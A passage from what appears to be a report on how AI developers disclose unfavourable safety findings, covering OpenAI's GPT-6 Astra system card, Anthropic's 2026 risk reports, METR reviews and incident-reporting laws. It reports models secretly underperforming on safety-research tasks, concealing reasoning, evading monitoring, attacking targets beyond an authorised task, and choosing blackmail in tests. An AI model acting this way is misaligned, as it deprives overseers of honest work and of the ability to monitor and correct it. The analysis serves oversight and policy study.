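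OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for this kind of control condition. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference between the two.

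| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs where Astra's reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs where its reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

OpenAI thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation, but it had not settled the cause. The gap grew by half when researchers told Astra to be careful. In logs of staff use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to hold back without telling the user in 0.25% of safety-related tasks and 0.11% of ordinary capabilities research tasks.

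IT之家's full headline described Astra as slacking off in research, with task completion down by nearly 40%. The relative figure is correct, but the absolute drop was six percentage points, and the headline did not mention that the tasks were safety research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo calling the finding "terrifying if true" and Marcus Williams writing that there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Both reactions are reasonable, because secret underperformance can slow safety research whatever its cause.

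OpenAI continued to publish unfavourable findings about its models. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported in its next system card that its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and that the new Astra was better at evading monitoring in some tests.

### The August risk report

Anthropic's record is more mixed. In August 2026 it published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, which bore on the risk of chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful for alarming information that the company did not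 have to reveal. He thought better of Anthropic for it, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders cannot check.

METR criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR later read both the public and private versions of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for faster AI progress.

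*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

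The public sentence was defensible, but it omitted the most important uncertainty. It also fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic exaggerates to impress investors. Investors would have welcomed faster progress, but crossing the threshold would have brought extra safety commitments and awkward questions.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez explains that the estimate covers tasks that are easy to measure, but her opening heading, "AI is now building AI twice as fast", omits this limit.

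Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons can be true, but either would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic withheld for safety and how much to protect its business.

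These cases suggest that the penalty affects the wording and detail of the leading developers' reports more than whether they publish. But the evidence is biased, because it would leave out any findings that a company suppressed.

### Bad news as advertising

Critics often suspect that companies publish reports of alarming behaviour because it makes their models look clever. Albergotti quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Shapira objects that by continuing to build AI, Anthropic makes the problem look solvable and building AI seem acceptable for anyone else.

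The suspicion that warnings serve as marketing is more plausible for some findings than others. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) covers the September launch of GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI said that the model could help companies find weaknesses in their systems, which also made those weaknesses "easier to exploit". This warning also describes a useful feature of the product. But OpenAI also cautioned that Astra sometimes tried to evade human monitoring, which no customer wants. It promoted the model with quite different examples, such as researching cat-sitters in 5 minutes and 27 seconds, a job that took a person half an hour.

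Blackmail falls in between because it requires planning and an understanding of people, but a business would be reluctant to give a model that does it access to company email. In the study by Hou and colleagues, people read a "Doomsday" packet that included Anthropic's blackmail experiment, and it did not measurably improve their opinion of AI as a worker. The experiment was therefore probably a poor advertisement, if Anthropic meant it as one.

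Readers who dismiss such reports as marketing can also miss useful advice. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra attacked targets outside its authorised task. It completed a simulated attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The behaviour fell substantially when the testers stated that anything not listed was out of bounds. A company that took the report for publicity would miss the chance to add that statement to its own instructions, leaving its systems more exposed than necessary.

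### Evaluators inside the laboratories

If outsiders can't tell what a developer tested, an obvious remedy is to give some of them access inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. These organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

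Earlier reviews varied widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

| Outside review in 2026 | Access | Developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August | Six days at OpenAI | No important redactions beyond those noted |
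| Misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| AI acceleration, November | Internal data over about 11 weeks, and staff interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

The review with the deepest access had the most redactions, probably because a review with little access contains few secrets to remove. A reader who judged these reviews by how little the developer had redacted would prefer the one based only on a report. METR's practice of disclosing whether redactions affected its conclusions is more useful than a count of redactions.

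Outside review changes documents. Anthropic gave METR a revised version of its February report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR expected similar changes to the public version, according to METR's review (2026). In another three-week exercise, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, according to METR's list of updates.

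Six days is very little time to investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that for a thorough investigation, investigators would need to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

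Developers still choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement. METR accepts no payment from them, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it could survive losing a developer's goodwill. But it could not do this work without access, and only a legal right to that access would end its dependence on developers.

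### Duties to report

Laws that require every developer to report incidents should reduce the disclosure penalty, because a rival that stayed silent would be breaking the law. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

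SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. The 2025 blackmail tests would therefore be exempt. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of hacking, not deception, so whether it would be exempt is arguable. Developers would probably not have to report a model that secretly underperforms on coding tasks.

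California keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish anonymised summaries. This protects companies that report honestly, much as American aviation authorities have long offered some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes. It also means customers can't use the reports to choose between developers.

A duty to report incidents can discourage developers from looking for them. A developer that monitors its agents closely will have more incidents to report than one that barely monitors them, which is the same problem as with the 10,000 trials in a regulator's files. Reporting duties work better when developers must also meet a minimum standard of monitoring and state how much activity they monitored.

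### Better reports

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers say how often the behaviour in each anecdote occurred and under what circumstances, include comparison conditions, and use more careful language. Following this advice, Anthropic could have introduced its 2025 finding by saying how many times it ran a fictional scenario that left the model only two options, and that the model chose blackmail in 84% of those runs. It could then have given the rates for other companies' models and for a version of the scenario that also offered an honest option.

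Journalists may cut such a sentence, but some keep the details. Bensinger reported that Astra was more likely than before to conceal or disguise its reasoning. Financial Express, describing the same system card, explained that one test measured whether Astra could alter its reasoning when instructed to. It did so in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Following such an instruction is different from hiding things unprompted, though OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes wrote less of its reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it. The article also reported that Astra produced roughly half as many serious warning flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

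Comparisons are harder to arrange because rivals must cooperate. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. OpenAI published results for two Claude models alongside results for four of its own. Anthropic warned that it had tested OpenAI's models without the extra instructions and filters in ChatGPT, so many of its findings would not carry over to that product. It also noted that designing test scenarios involves an enormous number of choices, which can let a company make a competitor look bad without falsifying anything.

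A neutral tester avoids that problem. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. When all four take part, none can gain by staying silent. Similarly, in the example of the two laboratories, if one outside tester ran 10,000 trials on each company's model, each company would have about 20 bad episodes to explain.
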